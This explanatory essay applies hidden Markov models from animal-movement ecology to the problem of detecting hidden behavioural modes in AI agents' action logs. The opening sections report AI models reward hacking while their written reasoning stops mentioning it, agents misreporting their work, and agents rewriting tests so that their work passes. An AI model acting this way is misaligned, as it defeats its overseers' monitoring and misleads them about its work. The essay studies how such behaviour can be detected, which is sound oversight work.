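# Inferring hidden behavioral modes of AI agents from action logs: what animal tracking has learned

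## How hidden states are inferred from a record of behavior

Ecologists fit wild animals with collars and tags to find out what the animals do when nobody is watching. Collars record position, and some tags also record acceleration or depth, but researchers have to infer behaviors such as foraging from these measurements. The usual tool for doing this systematically is the hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical model in which an unseen state switches over time and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. The method came to ecology from speech recognition (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017, *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*), and economists and roboticists also use it.

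Software agents built on language models leave a comparable record. The model reads the current state of its task, calls a tool (to search a codebase, edit a file or run a command), reads the result and repeats. The action log is the ordered record of these calls. It excludes the agent's written reasoning and its activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it runs. The log may show that the agent rewrote a test file, but no entry will label that behavior as deception. Inferring deception from the edit is like inferring foraging from an animal's positions, and ecologists have had longer to learn how such inferences go wrong.

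### Why anyone would use actions alone

Researchers can't read an elk's reasoning, but they can often read an AI agent's, because most current models write it out before they act. Ignoring it therefore needs a justification. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that reading this reasoning, called the "chain of thought" (CoT), can catch far more misbehavior than watching actions and outputs alone.

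One reason to infer hidden states from behavior is that an outside auditor of a commercial model usually gets neither its activations nor its full reasoning. Some of the reasoning may not exist as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the step-by-step thinking most reasoning models rely on.

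Written reasoning can also omit what the agent did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or collecting the reward for a task without properly doing it, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, features of the finished solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, but talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

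Those last two percentages are shares of the shortcuts taken and don't measure how often the model took one. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces. The run was small and didn't feed into any production model. In a comparable Google run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. At the end of the penalized run, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still came with a mention, so the reasoning had become less reliable evidence of shortcuts but was still useful.

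Anthropic has had the same kind of accident as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such exposure raises the risk that a model learns to hide things, but it does not prove that these models did.

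Reasoning can also be uninformative without any such pressure. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines agents that misreport their own work. Often the reasoning before the false report contains no plan to mislead, only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open how much of this is deceptive intent and how much is a writing habit that happens to deceive. In such cases, comparing the report with the action log can expose a falsehood that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

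### Turning a record into a sequence

An HMM needs observations in order, at regular intervals. An elk can rest or travel at any point on the map, so ecologists convert each track from raw coordinates into step lengths and turning angles. Michelot, Langrock and Patterson (2019) show the conversion on four elk from Canada in *moveHMM*, a guide to their software of that name. The first recorded position of one animal, elk-115, is 769.928 km east and 4992.847 km north on the map grid. The second is 766.875 km east and 4997.444 km north. The elk therefore moved 3.053 km west and 4.597 km north, a straight-line step of 5.52 km. The next step is 1.42 km long and nearly straight ahead, with a turn of 0.126 radians, or about 7 degrees. The step after that covers only 0.24 km and follows a turn of 2.38 radians, or 137 degrees, which takes the elk mostly back the way it came. A reader might label the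 long, straight steps "traveling" and the short step after the sharp turn "foraging". An HMM groups steps in much the same way using explicit probabilities, but the groups have no labels.

For an agent, the equivalent step is to replace each entry in the log with a symbol. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, apply rules in a fixed order. If a message contains a tool call, its symbol is the name of the function. Otherwise, the symbol is an action tag or, if there is none, a command from a block of code. If no rule matches, the symbol records who sent the message and what type of content it held. These rules reduce each of twelve public datasets to an alphabet of 6 to 42 symbols. Part of a coding run might read "user, search, edit, search, execute". Knowing the previous symbol removes 51 to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one.

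This conversion loses a lot of information, though. If the symbol is the name of the editing function, then repairing a program and quietly weakening the test that checks it are both recorded as "edit", and no later statistical analysis can distinguish them. Someone has to decide beforehand to give edits to test files their own symbol, which requires already having a theory of what misbehavior looks like. *ATLAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to sort the steps into abstract categories. These can preserve more of the meaning, but the data then depend on that model's judgment before any fitting begins.

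The time steps also differ, because a tracking collar records an animal's position at fixed intervals, while one entry in an action log may cover a second of work or an hour.

### The parts of the model

S<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state at step t, and X<sub>t</sub> is the observation at that step. The modeler picks the number of states, N, and the model has three sets of probabilities. The starting probabilities are those of each state at the first step. The transition matrix is an N-by-N table whose entry γ<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of moving from state i to state j at the next step, so its diagonal holds the probabilities of staying in the same state. The emission distributions, one for each state, give the probabilities of the possible observations in that state. These cover step lengths and turning angles for an elk, and would give the probability of each symbol for an agent.

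One of the model's two independence assumptions is the Markov assumption, under which the next state depends only on the current one: Pr(S<sub>t</sub> | all earlier states) = Pr(S<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>t−1</sub>). People tend to forget that this makes the chance of leaving a state independent of how long the animal has been in it. If a state persists with probability 0.9, the chance of leaving it is one in ten at every step, whether the animal has just lain down or has been lying there all afternoon. The average stay is ten steps, but the most likely length is one step.

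The other assumption, conditional independence, is that once the current state is fixed, the observation does not depend on earlier observations or earlier states. Neighboring observations can then resemble each other only because they share a state. McClintock, Langrock and colleagues acknowledge in *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* that both assumptions are strong. Their tutorial uses an hour of body-acceleration data from a striated caracara, a bird of prey, and neighboring seconds in that record resembled each other more than the fitted model could account for. An agent that retries the same failing command six times would fit conditional independence poorly for the same reason.

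Cho and colleagues build a simpler sequence model than an HMM from their symbols. It has one state for each symbol, plus a starting state, so anyone can read the current state directly from the log. They consider HMM states uninterpretable by comparison. That criticism is fair, but the reason to use an HMM is that its states can represent something behind the actions, which a state that is just the last action cannot do.

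### An example by hand

An animal might have two states, slow and fast. It is equally likely to start in either, and from one step to the next it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. A long step has probability 0.1 in the slow state and 0.7 in the fast state, so a short step has probability 0.9 in the slow state and 0.3 in the fast state. The animal's collar records a short step, then two long ones. After each step, how probable is it that the animal is in the fast state?

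The forward algorithm answers this with one running weight for each state. At the first step the weight is the starting probability times the probability of the observation. At every later step it takes the old weights, passes them through the transition matrix, and multiplies by the probability of the new observation:

weight<sub>t</sub>(j) = [sum over i of weight<sub>t−1</sub>(i) × γ<sub>ij</sub>] × Pr(X<sub>t</sub> | state j)

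| Step | Observed | Weight for slow | Weight for fast | Probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | long | (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.042 | (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9) × 0.7 = 0.126 | 0.75 |
| 3 | long | (0.042 × 0.9 + 0.126 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.00504 | (0.042 × 0.1 + 0.126 × 0.9) × 0.7 = 0.08232 | 0.94 |

The last column, the estimated probability of the fast state, is the fast weight divided by the sum of the two weights. A long step is seven times as probable in the fast state as in the slow one, so each long step multiplies the odds of the fast state by seven. Between observations, the transition matrix moves this probability back toward 0.5, because the animal may have switched states. For example, the probability is 0.25 after the first step and rises to 0.30 before the second observation is taken into account.

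The two final weights add up to 0.08736, which is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence short, long, long, whatever the states were. Statisticians call this the likelihood. With three steps and two states there are only eight possible state sequences, and adding up their probabilities would give the same number. The caracara record has 3,600 observations, and McClintock and colleagues fitted four states to it, so there are 4 to the power of 3,600 possible sequences. The forward algorithm needs only tens of thousands of multiplications for the same record.

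### Decoding and fitting

Once the model is in place, decoding assigns a hidden state to each step. Local decoding picks the most probable state for each step separately, using the entire record. Later observations can change the result considerably. In the example, the probability that the animal was fast at the first step is 0.25 based on that step alone, but 0.70 when the two long steps that follow are included. Someone monitoring an agent live would have only the first estimate at that point, while someone auditing the log afterwards would have the second. Global decoding uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the single most probable sequence of states for the whole record. In the example, this is fast, fast, fast, with a probability of 68%, followed by slow, fast, fast, with 23%. The algorithm returns only the best sequence, without showing how close the alternatives were, so a plot of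 the decoded states can hide a lot of uncertainty. On the caracara data, local and global decoding agreed for more than 95% of the time steps.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from the same record. Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the starting probabilities, transition matrix and emission distributions that make the observed sequence as probable as possible. A computer starts from a guess, runs the forward algorithm to get the likelihood, adjusts the values, and repeats for as long as the likelihood rises. The search can stop at a local maximum, where small changes no longer help but a quite different set of values would fit better. Michelot and colleagues call the choice of starting values crucial and advise trying several sets, though they concede that even then there is usually no certainty of having found the best fit. The fitted states are identified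 only by number, and the numbering is arbitrary.

### Three uses, with different burdens of proof

How meaningful the states need to be depends on what the model is for. Pohle and colleagues distinguish three uses, one of which is forecasting. Analysts have forecast share returns well with HMMs, though it is not reasonable to think that a market has a fixed handful of true states. The states are a convenience in this use, and a model with five is the better choice if it forecasts better than a model with three.

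In supervised classification, the analyst trains the model on data labeled with known states, then applies it to new data. Much speech and gesture recognition works this way. The labels determine how many states there are and what each one means. Ecologists rarely have such labels, because labeling requires someone to have watched the animal.

Unsupervised discovery is the standard use in movement ecology. The researcher doesn't define the states beforehand and hopes to learn from the fit which behaviors there are. The number of states is hardest to choose in this use, because the usual statistical criteria tend to favor more states than anyone can interpret. The researcher then has to interpret the states after fitting, mostly from their emission distributions. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial on the action logs of people taking tests on a computer,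 likewise recommends looking at which actions each state tends to produce, then working out what stage of problem-solving it could represent.

All three uses apply to agents too. People might use a model to forecast an agent's next tool call, recognize a kind of cheating they have already labeled in other runs, or look for a kind of behavior nobody has described yet. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Good forecasts of the next tool call do not show that the model's hidden states correspond to anything in the agent.

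### State, mode and disposition

From here on, we distinguish hidden states, modes and dispositions. A hidden state is a category in a fitted model. A mode is a real, recurring way of behaving, such as resting or foraging. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions.

For the caracara, the hidden states matched behavioral modes tolerably well. The biologists who collected the data expected four levels of activity. McClintock and colleagues fitted four states, which could plausibly be resting (31% of the hour), minimal activity such as preening (27%), moderate activity such as walking or digging (27%), and flight (14%). They still warn that nothing formally guarantees such a match, because the data determine the states, which may not be the ones the researcher had in mind.

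A disposition is harder to infer from a log than a mode, because the conditions that trigger it may never have occurred. For example, a coding agent might be disposed to rewrite the tests whenever an honest fix fails and the test files are editable. If every task in the log had an easy honest fix, the agent would never have rewritten a test, and its log would look the same as that of an agent without the disposition. An HMM couldn't detect the disposition from this log, because it only summarizes behavior that took place.

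Evidence about dispositions usually comes from comparisons across tasks, conditions or agents. For example, *why do models task game* reports that, across many models, those that cheat more on agentic tasks also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. A general propensity could explain both behaviors. The post describes its evidence as weak and suggests that both rates may instead follow from something like the developer's priorities.

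Switching within a run can also be confused with differences between runs. The standard HMM describes an animal or agent that moves between states during a record. But an agent might instead behave one way throughout one trajectory and another way throughout the next, or two agents might simply differ. If the persistence in the worked example is 1 instead of 0.9, the animal is either slow for good or fast for good. The probability of "fast" after each step of short, long, long is then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.94, and the final figure is the same as before. The whole sequence has probability 0.087 if the animal can switch and 0.078 if it cannot, so three steps only slightly favor switching. An agent that slips in and out of cheating during every run could have the same total number of cheating actions as one that cheats throughout a few runs and never in the rest, so telling them apart takes longer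 records, and more of them.

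## Elk: two movement modes and the problem of interchangeable labels

The four elk in the *moveHMM* guide come from a small dataset that movement ecologists have reanalyzed for two decades. Morales, Haydon and colleagues (2004), in *Extracting More Out of Relocation Data*, first used the tracks to infer behavioral states and concluded that elk in east-central Ontario move in two ways. An "encamped" elk takes small daily steps and turns sharply, while an "exploratory" elk covers several kilometers a day and keeps roughly to its direction. Later authors have applied these names to other species.

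There isn't much data behind them. Elk-115, whose first steps appear in the previous section, has 194 daily positions, according to *Bayesian inference for multistate 'step and turn' animal movement in continuous time* (2017), which reanalyzes only that elk's data. The public data doesn't include the times of day.

### Seven models for four elk

A random walk generates a track by drawing each day's distance from one distribution and its change of direction from another. Morales and colleagues fitted mixtures of random walks, in which each day's movement comes from one of several walks with different distributions. According to Gurarie's 2016 workshop slides, *What is the animals doing?*, they modeled the distances with a Weibull distribution (a flexible curve for positive numbers) and the turns with a wrapped Cauchy distribution (a curve with one peak, bent around a circle).

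The code that accompanies the paper, *Supplement 1. The WinBUGS code for analysis of movement paths*, covers seven models. "Single" has one walk for every day. "Double" has two, and "Double with Covariates" also uses the habitat the elk is in to decide which walk a day belongs to. "Double Switch" adds a transition matrix, which makes it a two-state HMM. "Switch Constrained" is a restricted version, and "Triple Switch" has three walks. In "Switch with Covariates", the chance of switching depends on how close the elk is to features of the landscape:

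Pr(switch from state 1 to state 2) = exp(β + Σ m<sub>h</sub>d<sub>h</sub>) / (1 + exp(β + Σ m<sub>h</sub>d<sub>h</sub>))

Here d<sub>h</sub> is the distance to habitat h, and m<sub>h</sub> is the strength of that habitat's effect. If no habitat has an effect and β is −2.2, the elk switches modes on about one day in ten.

Morales and colleagues fitted the models by Bayesian methods. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution over parameter values that represents beliefs before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior, which represents beliefs after seeing the data. This posterior has no simple formula, so a program called a sampler moves through the possible parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the analyst averages over the visits. The script in the supplement runs four of these sequences, called chains,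 from different starting points for 50,000 updates each.

A model with more walks will nearly always fit better, so the number of walks can't be chosen by fit alone. The supplement therefore includes code for a posterior predictive check, which compares the real track with tracks simulated from the fitted model. An online worked analysis, *Movement of Elk (Cervus canadensis) reintroduced in Bancroft, Ontario*, runs this check on 162 days of data from one elk. It simulates thousands of tracks from a single walk and measures how strongly each day's distance resembles the distances up to 60 days earlier. The single walk could not reproduce the pattern in the real track because it draws each day's movement independently. This is good evidence against one unchanging walk but weaker evidence for two behaviors, since a slow seasonal change would also make neighboring days alike.

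The same analysis then fits two walks with switching. Its estimates are below, with 95% intervals for the two Weibull parameters.

| Estimate | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull rate, a | 3.67 (2.88 to 4.62) | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.48) |
| Weibull shape, b | 1.07 (0.92 to 1.23) | 1.08 (0.65 to 1.58) |
| Typical turn | 150 degrees | 1 degree |
| Concentration of turns (0 = none, 1 = total) | 0.23 | 0.58 |
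| Chance of staying in the state the next day | 0.91 | 0.67 |

When b is close to 1, the average step is roughly 1/a, so this elk moved about 0.3 km a day in state 1 and 5 km a day in state 2. Stays averaged about eleven days in state 1 and three in state 2. The speeds differ so much that two states seem a sensible description. Morales and colleagues also settled on two, although their three-walk model of another animal, elk-163, had an extra state for its fastest movement.

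### Why the numbers mean nothing

The data don't determine which of these states is number 1. In the previous section's worked example, which had a slow state and a fast state, the sequence short, long, long had a probability of 0.08736 under the model. If we call the fast state 1 and the slow state 2, and relabel every probability to match, the forward algorithm produces the same table with two columns swapped, and the total is still 0.08736.

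This holds for any HMM. The likelihood is a sum with one term for each possible sequence of states. Renumbering the states reorders these terms without changing their values, so the total stays the same. N states can be numbered in N! ways (N × (N−1) × … × 1), so there are N! equally good best fits: 2 for two states, 6 for three and 24 for four.

*label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015), a guide to software for the problem, extends the argument to Bayesian fitting. If the prior treats all states alike, multiplying it by the likelihood gives a posterior with the same N! matching regions. In a sampler that explores all of them, the encamped state will sometimes be number 1 and sometimes number 2, which is called label switching.

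Swapped labels make each state's averages meaningless. In the worked analysis, the elk moved about 0.3 km per day when encamped and 5 km per day when exploratory. If the sampler swaps the labels half the time, the average speed for both states comes out at about 2.7 km per day, which describes neither mode. Swapping also distorts the daily state assignments. The elk was almost certainly exploratory on day 4 and had a 44% chance of being exploratory on day 32, but with labels swapping half the time, both days would come out at 50%.

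Two identical averages look wrong, but the errors from occasional label swapping are harder to notice. If the labels are exchanged in only a tenth of the samples, the averages become 0.8 and 4.5 km per day, which an ecologist could easily believe.

A sampler that never swaps labels also has a problem. Papastamoulis points out that it can't have converged on the whole posterior without switching, because it has stayed in one region and missed the others. This does no harm for the labels alone, since the regions are copies of each other, but a sampler that can't cross between copies may also miss a region that differs in substance.

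### Ordering the states

The simplest remedy is to impose an order on the states. The code in the worked elk analysis defines the rate a of state 1 as the rate of state 2 plus a positive number, so state 1 always has the larger a, which here means shorter steps. This works because the two intervals for a, 2.88 to 4.62 and 0.05 to 0.48, are far apart.

Ordering the states by the shape b instead would not have kept the labels consistent. The estimates of b are 1.07 and 1.08, and the whole interval for state 1 lies inside the interval for state 2, so which state has the larger b in a given sample is close to random. The rule "state 1 has the smaller b" would therefore make state 1 encamped in about half the samples and exploratory in the rest, and the two states' average speeds would again move closer together.

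With two elk states, speed is the obvious parameter to order by. With more states, there may be no single parameter that separates them all, because some pairs might differ only in speed and others only in turning. Papastamoulis writes that an ordering works well only when it separates the matching regions of the posterior, "which is rarely true".

*Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (Rotous et al., 2024) orders the states by their means for muskox movements, where an order makes sense. For sound recordings of Cape gannets, a seabird, it runs the sampler without this ordering and sorts out the labels afterwards.

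### Relabeling the samples afterwards

Relabeling after the fact means renumbering the states in each sample so that the samples agree on which state is which. Stephens proposed one of the first principled methods in 2000. The algorithm uses each sample to compute a table with the probability of each state on each day. It averages these tables, then renumbers the states in each sample to bring its table as close as possible to the average. It repeats these two steps until the tables get no closer to the average.

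Papastamoulis rates this method as very efficient at finding the right numbering, but it needs every table in memory. With 15,000 samples of the elk's 162 days and two states, the tables contain 4.9 million numbers, which fit easily. The same number of samples for the caracara's 3,600 seconds and four states would produce 216 million.

Other methods in the package compare each sample with a single reference, or pivot, usually the most probable sample. One picks the numbering whose parameter values are closest to the pivot's. Another, called ECR, picks the numbering that puts the most days in the same state as the pivot. Both depend on a good pivot. A version of ECR starts from a random pivot and improves it step by step, but it is not guaranteed to end with a good one.

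A probabilistic alternative treats the right numbering as uncertain and weighs all N! possible numberings of the N states for each sample. Ten states have 3.6 million possible numberings, so this method is practical only for models with few states.

All of these methods except the probabilistic one return a single numbering per sample, even when two states are so similar that either numbering would fit about equally well. Relabeling can undo a swap between an encamped state and an exploratory one. But if two states overlap almost completely, there is no correct numbering, and choosing the best match every time can make the states look more distinct than the data justify.

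### Quantities that do not depend on labels

An analyst can also avoid the labels by using quantities that don't depend on how the states are numbered, such as the probability that an elk was in the same state on days 4 and 5, or the forecast of tomorrow's distance. The analyst can safely average these over all samples, however often the sampler swaps the labels.

The drawback is that ecologists can learn that days 4 and 5 belong together, but not that the elk was exploratory on both, which is usually the kind of thing they want to know. To learn that, they have to identify a state by some property, such as faster movement, and if the states overlap on that property, they have the ordering problem again.

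Green (2018), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, goes further and argues that the labels were never something to infer. A mixture of two walks is a set of parameter values, each with a weight. For the elk, the set contains a short-stepped walk that often doubles back and a long-stepped walk that goes straight, with more weight on the first. We number the walks only because writing the model as a formula requires it, and Green calls the labels "artificial creatures of the choice of representation". We can learn from the data only about the weighted set as a whole. The exception is when the analyst knows the groups beforehand and gives them different priors, because then the posterior is no longer symmetric.

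I find no good reply to this about the numbering, and the mathematics of HMMs supports it. *Bayesian inference for spline-based hidden Markov models* (Chen and Finkenstädt Rand, 2020) cites a proof that the data can identify everything in an HMM except the numbering of the states, even without assuming a particular shape for the emission distributions. The conditions are mild (chiefly that no two states have the same emission distribution), but the result assumes that an HMM generated the data.

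Green also warns against the temptation to treat fitted groups as real, which relabeling can't remove. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that a body measurement of female shore crabs had a lopsided distribution, and speculated that the population was splitting in two. Karl Pearson fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the data the following year. Two curves can fit a lopsided distribution well whether or not there are two kinds of crab. Either way, the fitted model gives a probability that any given crab belongs to group 1, just as the elk model gives a probability that any given day belongs to a particular movement mode.

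### Matching states between fits and between animals

Label switching happens within a single sampler run. Maximum-likelihood fitting has no samples to average, so each fit has one fixed numbering. But analysts are supposed to repeat the fit from several starting values, and the encamped state may be number 1 in one fit and number 2 in the next. The numbering can also differ between elk when analysts fit each one separately.

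Renumbering solves this only if the fits found the same states. Suppose one elk has states at 0.3 and 5 km per day and another has states at 2 and 6. Sorting by speed pairs 0.3 with 2, and any matching algorithm will produce some pairing, but judging whether the paired states are the same behavior requires knowledge of elk. Comparing models with different numbers of states is harder still. The three-walk model of elk-163 adds a state for the fastest movement and may assign it some days previously labeled "exploratory", so that label would no longer cover the same days.

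A joint fit avoids the need to match state labels across elk. *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016) fits one two-state HMM to all four elk and assumes they share every parameter, so state 1 is the same state in every elk. However, the model has no separate state for an elk that habitually drifts 2 km a day, so each of that elk's days must be classified as either slow or fast.

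Joint fitting also makes the states easier to estimate. Jonsen (2016), in *Joint estimation over multiple individuals improves behavioural state inference from animal movement*, tested this on simulated tracks, where the true states are known. The models had a fast, direct state and a slow state with frequent reversals. The joint fit recovered the states more accurately than fitting each track separately in all six scenarios, each with 50 tracks of 200 positions. The gain was largest when the positions had the big, irregular errors of the Argos satellite system, and very small with GPS-like errors or none. States with similar movement patterns were hard to tell apart under either method.

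Jonsen then analyzed 6,578 Argos positions from ten Weddell seals in Antarctica. For seven of the seals, separate fits gave almost no information about how likely the animal was to stay in the fast state, with intervals covering more than half of all possible values. These seals mostly stay in one area, so a single track contains few clear changes of behavior. The joint fit gave much narrower intervals and identified bursts of fast movement lasting 6 to 24 hours that the separate fits had missed or blurred.

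I would discount these results a little. All the simulated tracks within a scenario were generated with the same parameter values, so the assumption that individuals are identical was true by design. Nobody knew the seals' true states, and a narrower interval is an improvement only if the seals really are alike. Jonsen concedes that the method paints all individuals "with the same brush", which is tolerable for locating behaviors on a track but poor for studying how individuals differ. The usual compromise is a hierarchical model, in which each animal has its own parameters, drawn from a common distribution. Estimates for a seal with an uninformative track then rely more on data from the other seals. Morales and colleagues' supplement includes a hierarchical version of the switching model.

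### Giving a state a name

Even if the labels are stable and the states match across all four elk, somebody still has to name the states, and no algorithm addresses that problem. *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* finds that the elk tend to reverse direction in state 1 and keep going in state 2, and says it "seems reasonable" to reuse the names "encamped" and "exploratory". Those names are fair as descriptions of the tracks.

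*momentuHMM* (2017), a guide to another software package, applies the same names to an African elephant and classifies 74% of its time steps as encamped and 26% as exploratory. But the elephant's steps are one hour long and the elk's are one day. The worked elk analysis measures only the distance between an elk's positions at successive midnights, so an elk that walks 4 km to a meadow and returns by midnight would count as encamped. An elephant making the same trip could count as exploratory for several hours. The two "encamped" states may therefore have little in common beyond their name and rough shape.

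An earlier paper by McClintock and coauthors goes further and treats "exploratory" and "encamped" in elk as equivalent to "traveling" and "foraging" in grey seals. But "encamped" means only that an animal stays in one place, where it may be sleeping rather than foraging. In a set of slides, Gurarie raises this objection to a related method for finding places where animals linger. That method fails when animals feed on the move, as fur seals do, or when they move less while resting or processing prey than while hunting.

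Morales and colleagues have some evidence beyond the shape of the tracks. Elk encamped in open habitat, meaning farm fields and opened forest, while the exploratory state was not tied to any particular habitat. That fits with feeding, but also with other reasons for staying in a field. Some of their models use habitat to assign the states, so in those models the link between state and habitat is partly built in. Confirming that an encamped elk is feeding requires evidence from outside the model, ideally from someone watching the elk.

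Some ecologists choose more cautious labels. *Fast and scalable inference in hidden Markov models with Gaussian fields* (2026) fits near-hourly GPS tracks of lions in Botswana and describes its two states only as predominantly inactive and more active. Adding a third state split the active one into two that overlapped heavily and rarely lasted, so the analysis kept two. Hourly positions can't support a much more specific label, such as "hunting".

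## Muskox: why statistical criteria ask for too many states

The researchers who analyzed the lion tracks compared models with two and three states, but most movement studies that use HMMs fix the number of states at two or three before fitting anything, according to Li and Bolker (2017). Choosing the number of states is called order selection, and statisticians have standard criteria for doing it from the data. Pohle and colleagues studied why these criteria tend to favor too many states on animal tracks, first with simulated animals whose true number of states they knew, then with a muskox, a large Arctic herbivore.

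### Three criteria and what they aim at

A larger model nearly always fits better, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for size. In the formulas below, L is the model's highest likelihood, p is its number of parameters, T is the number of observations, and log is the natural logarithm. The preferred model is the one with the lowest value.

- Akaike information criterion: AIC = −2 log L + 2p
- Bayesian information criterion: BIC = −2 log L + p log T
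- Integrated completed likelihood: ICL = −2 log L<sub>c</sub> + p log T

AIC is designed to select models that predict well. A model describes the data it was fitted to better than new data from the same source, and in large samples log L overstates its performance on new data by about p. AIC corrects for this by subtracting p from log L, then multiplies the result by −2 by convention.

BIC is designed to select the model most likely to be true. For large samples, the model with the lowest BIC is approximately the one with the highest posterior probability. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are eight or more observations. For a record of 25,000 observations, the penalty for each parameter is about 10 points under BIC and 2 under AIC.

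ICL also depends on how clearly the model sorts the observations into states. L sums over every possible sequence of states, whereas L<sub>c</sub> includes only the one that the Viterbi algorithm returns. In the worked example of the slow and fast animal, that sequence accounted for 68% of L, so ICL exceeds BIC by −2 log 0.68, or about 0.8 points. If two states overlap so much that many sequences are plausible, the best one accounts for little of L and the extra penalty is large. *Hidden Markov Models with mixtures as emission distributions* (2012) derives a closely related formula in which the extra term is the entropy of the hidden states, a standard measure of uncertainty.

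### Why the usual justification is weak for HMMs

The derivations of AIC and BIC rely on the likelihood having, with enough data, a peak at the true parameter values and falling away from it in every direction. If the animal has two states and the model has three, there is no such peak. The third state could be a copy of the second and share its time in any proportion. It could also have zero probability of occurring, in which case its step lengths could be anything. All these settings fit equally well. The surplus parameters cannot be identified from the data, so counting them is no longer a good measure of how freely the model can fit noise.

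In an ordinary model comparison, adding ten unnecessary parameters raises twice the log-likelihood by about ten on average, however long the record. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (Gassiat and Rousseau, 2012) points out that this increase has no upper limit for HMMs with too many states. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2016) adds that the problem arises even when comparing one state with two.

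*Determine the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models via Marginal Likelihood* (Chen, Fuh and Kao, 2024) describes a further problem for models whose states have bell-shaped emission distributions of different widths. The distribution for a surplus state can be centered on a single observation, with its width shrinking toward zero. The probability density at that point then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood of the whole record.

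Statisticians have proved that some criteria work, mostly in easier cases. When the observations come from a finite set of symbols, certain penalized criteria find the right number of states given enough data. Yonekura, Beskos and Singh (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models*, proved that BIC eventually settles on the right model among nested HMMs, while AIC keeps making occasional mistakes however much data there is. But they say their analysis does not cover choosing the number of states. Chen and colleagues have a proof for that problem, using a method that averages the likelihood over a prior instead of maximizing it, which removes the infinite peaks.

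All these proofs that a criterion finds the right number of states assume that the data came from an HMM of the kind being fitted, which is never quite true for a real animal.

Cross-validated likelihood needs weaker assumptions. The analyst fits the model to part of the record and measures how probable the rest is under that model. This is difficult with an HMM because neighboring observations depend on each other, so removing some disrupts the sequence. Celeux and Durand (2008), in *Selecting Hidden Markov Model State Number with Cross-Validated Likelihood*, tried two solutions: splitting the record in half by a fixed rule, and treating the held-out observations as missing. They called the half-sampling version promising, but Pohle and colleagues conclude from the same simulations that cross-validation did no better than BIC at finding an adequate number of states. Pohle and colleagues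 left it out of their own comparison because it takes too long to compute and should behave much like AIC in large samples.

Cross-validation also has a more basic limitation here. It protects against fitting noise, which does not recur in the held-out data, but a daily rhythm or an oddly shaped distribution of step lengths does recur. A state that absorbs one of these will therefore improve predictions on the held-out data too. Such a state is useful for forecasting but need not correspond to a behavior.

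### Seven ways to get an extra state

Pohle and colleagues simulated an animal with exactly two states. Its steps averaged 0.5 units in the slow state and 4 in the fast state, and it stayed in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. In each of seven scenarios they changed one feature of this animal, and in an eighth they left it unchanged as a benchmark. For each scenario they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations and fitted ordinary HMMs with two to five states, which did not account for the change. They ran each fit from 150 random starting points, so local maxima are unlikely to explain the results.

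The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each criterion chose the stated number of states. Two is always correct.

| What the fitted model leaves out | AIC: two | BIC: two | BIC: three | ICL: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors in 0.5% of observations | 0 | 30 | 70 | 58 |
| Heavy-tailed steps in the fast state | 0 | 0 | 100 | 26 |
| Switching that depends on time of day | 0 | 14 | 84 | 100 |
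| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 15 | 96 |
| Stays with a typical length | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0 | 2 | 98 | 92 |
| Correlated observations within a state | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Nothing (benchmark) | 37 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the benchmark, where the model was exactly right, BIC chose the correct number of states every time, even though its theoretical basis is weak. Misspecification therefore looks like the main cause of BIC's errors elsewhere. AIC chose too many states in 63% of the benchmark runs, so misspecification can't explain all of its excess.

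In the outlier scenario, BIC chose three states in 70% of runs, although only 25 of the 5,000 observations had an error added. The errors were between 10 and 20 units, much like those a GPS collar might produce under poor satellite coverage. The third state had an average step of about 16 units, so it evidently captured the errors. This also improved the estimated average for the fast state, which the errors had pulled up to 4.11 in the two-state model. With three states it was 3.99, very close to the true value of 4. BIC favors the extra state because it improves the model's fit, but no behavior corresponds to it. Outliers can also distort the number of states outside ecology. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) found that estimates of this number were robust to mild contamination of the data but became inaccurate when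 the contamination had heavier tails.

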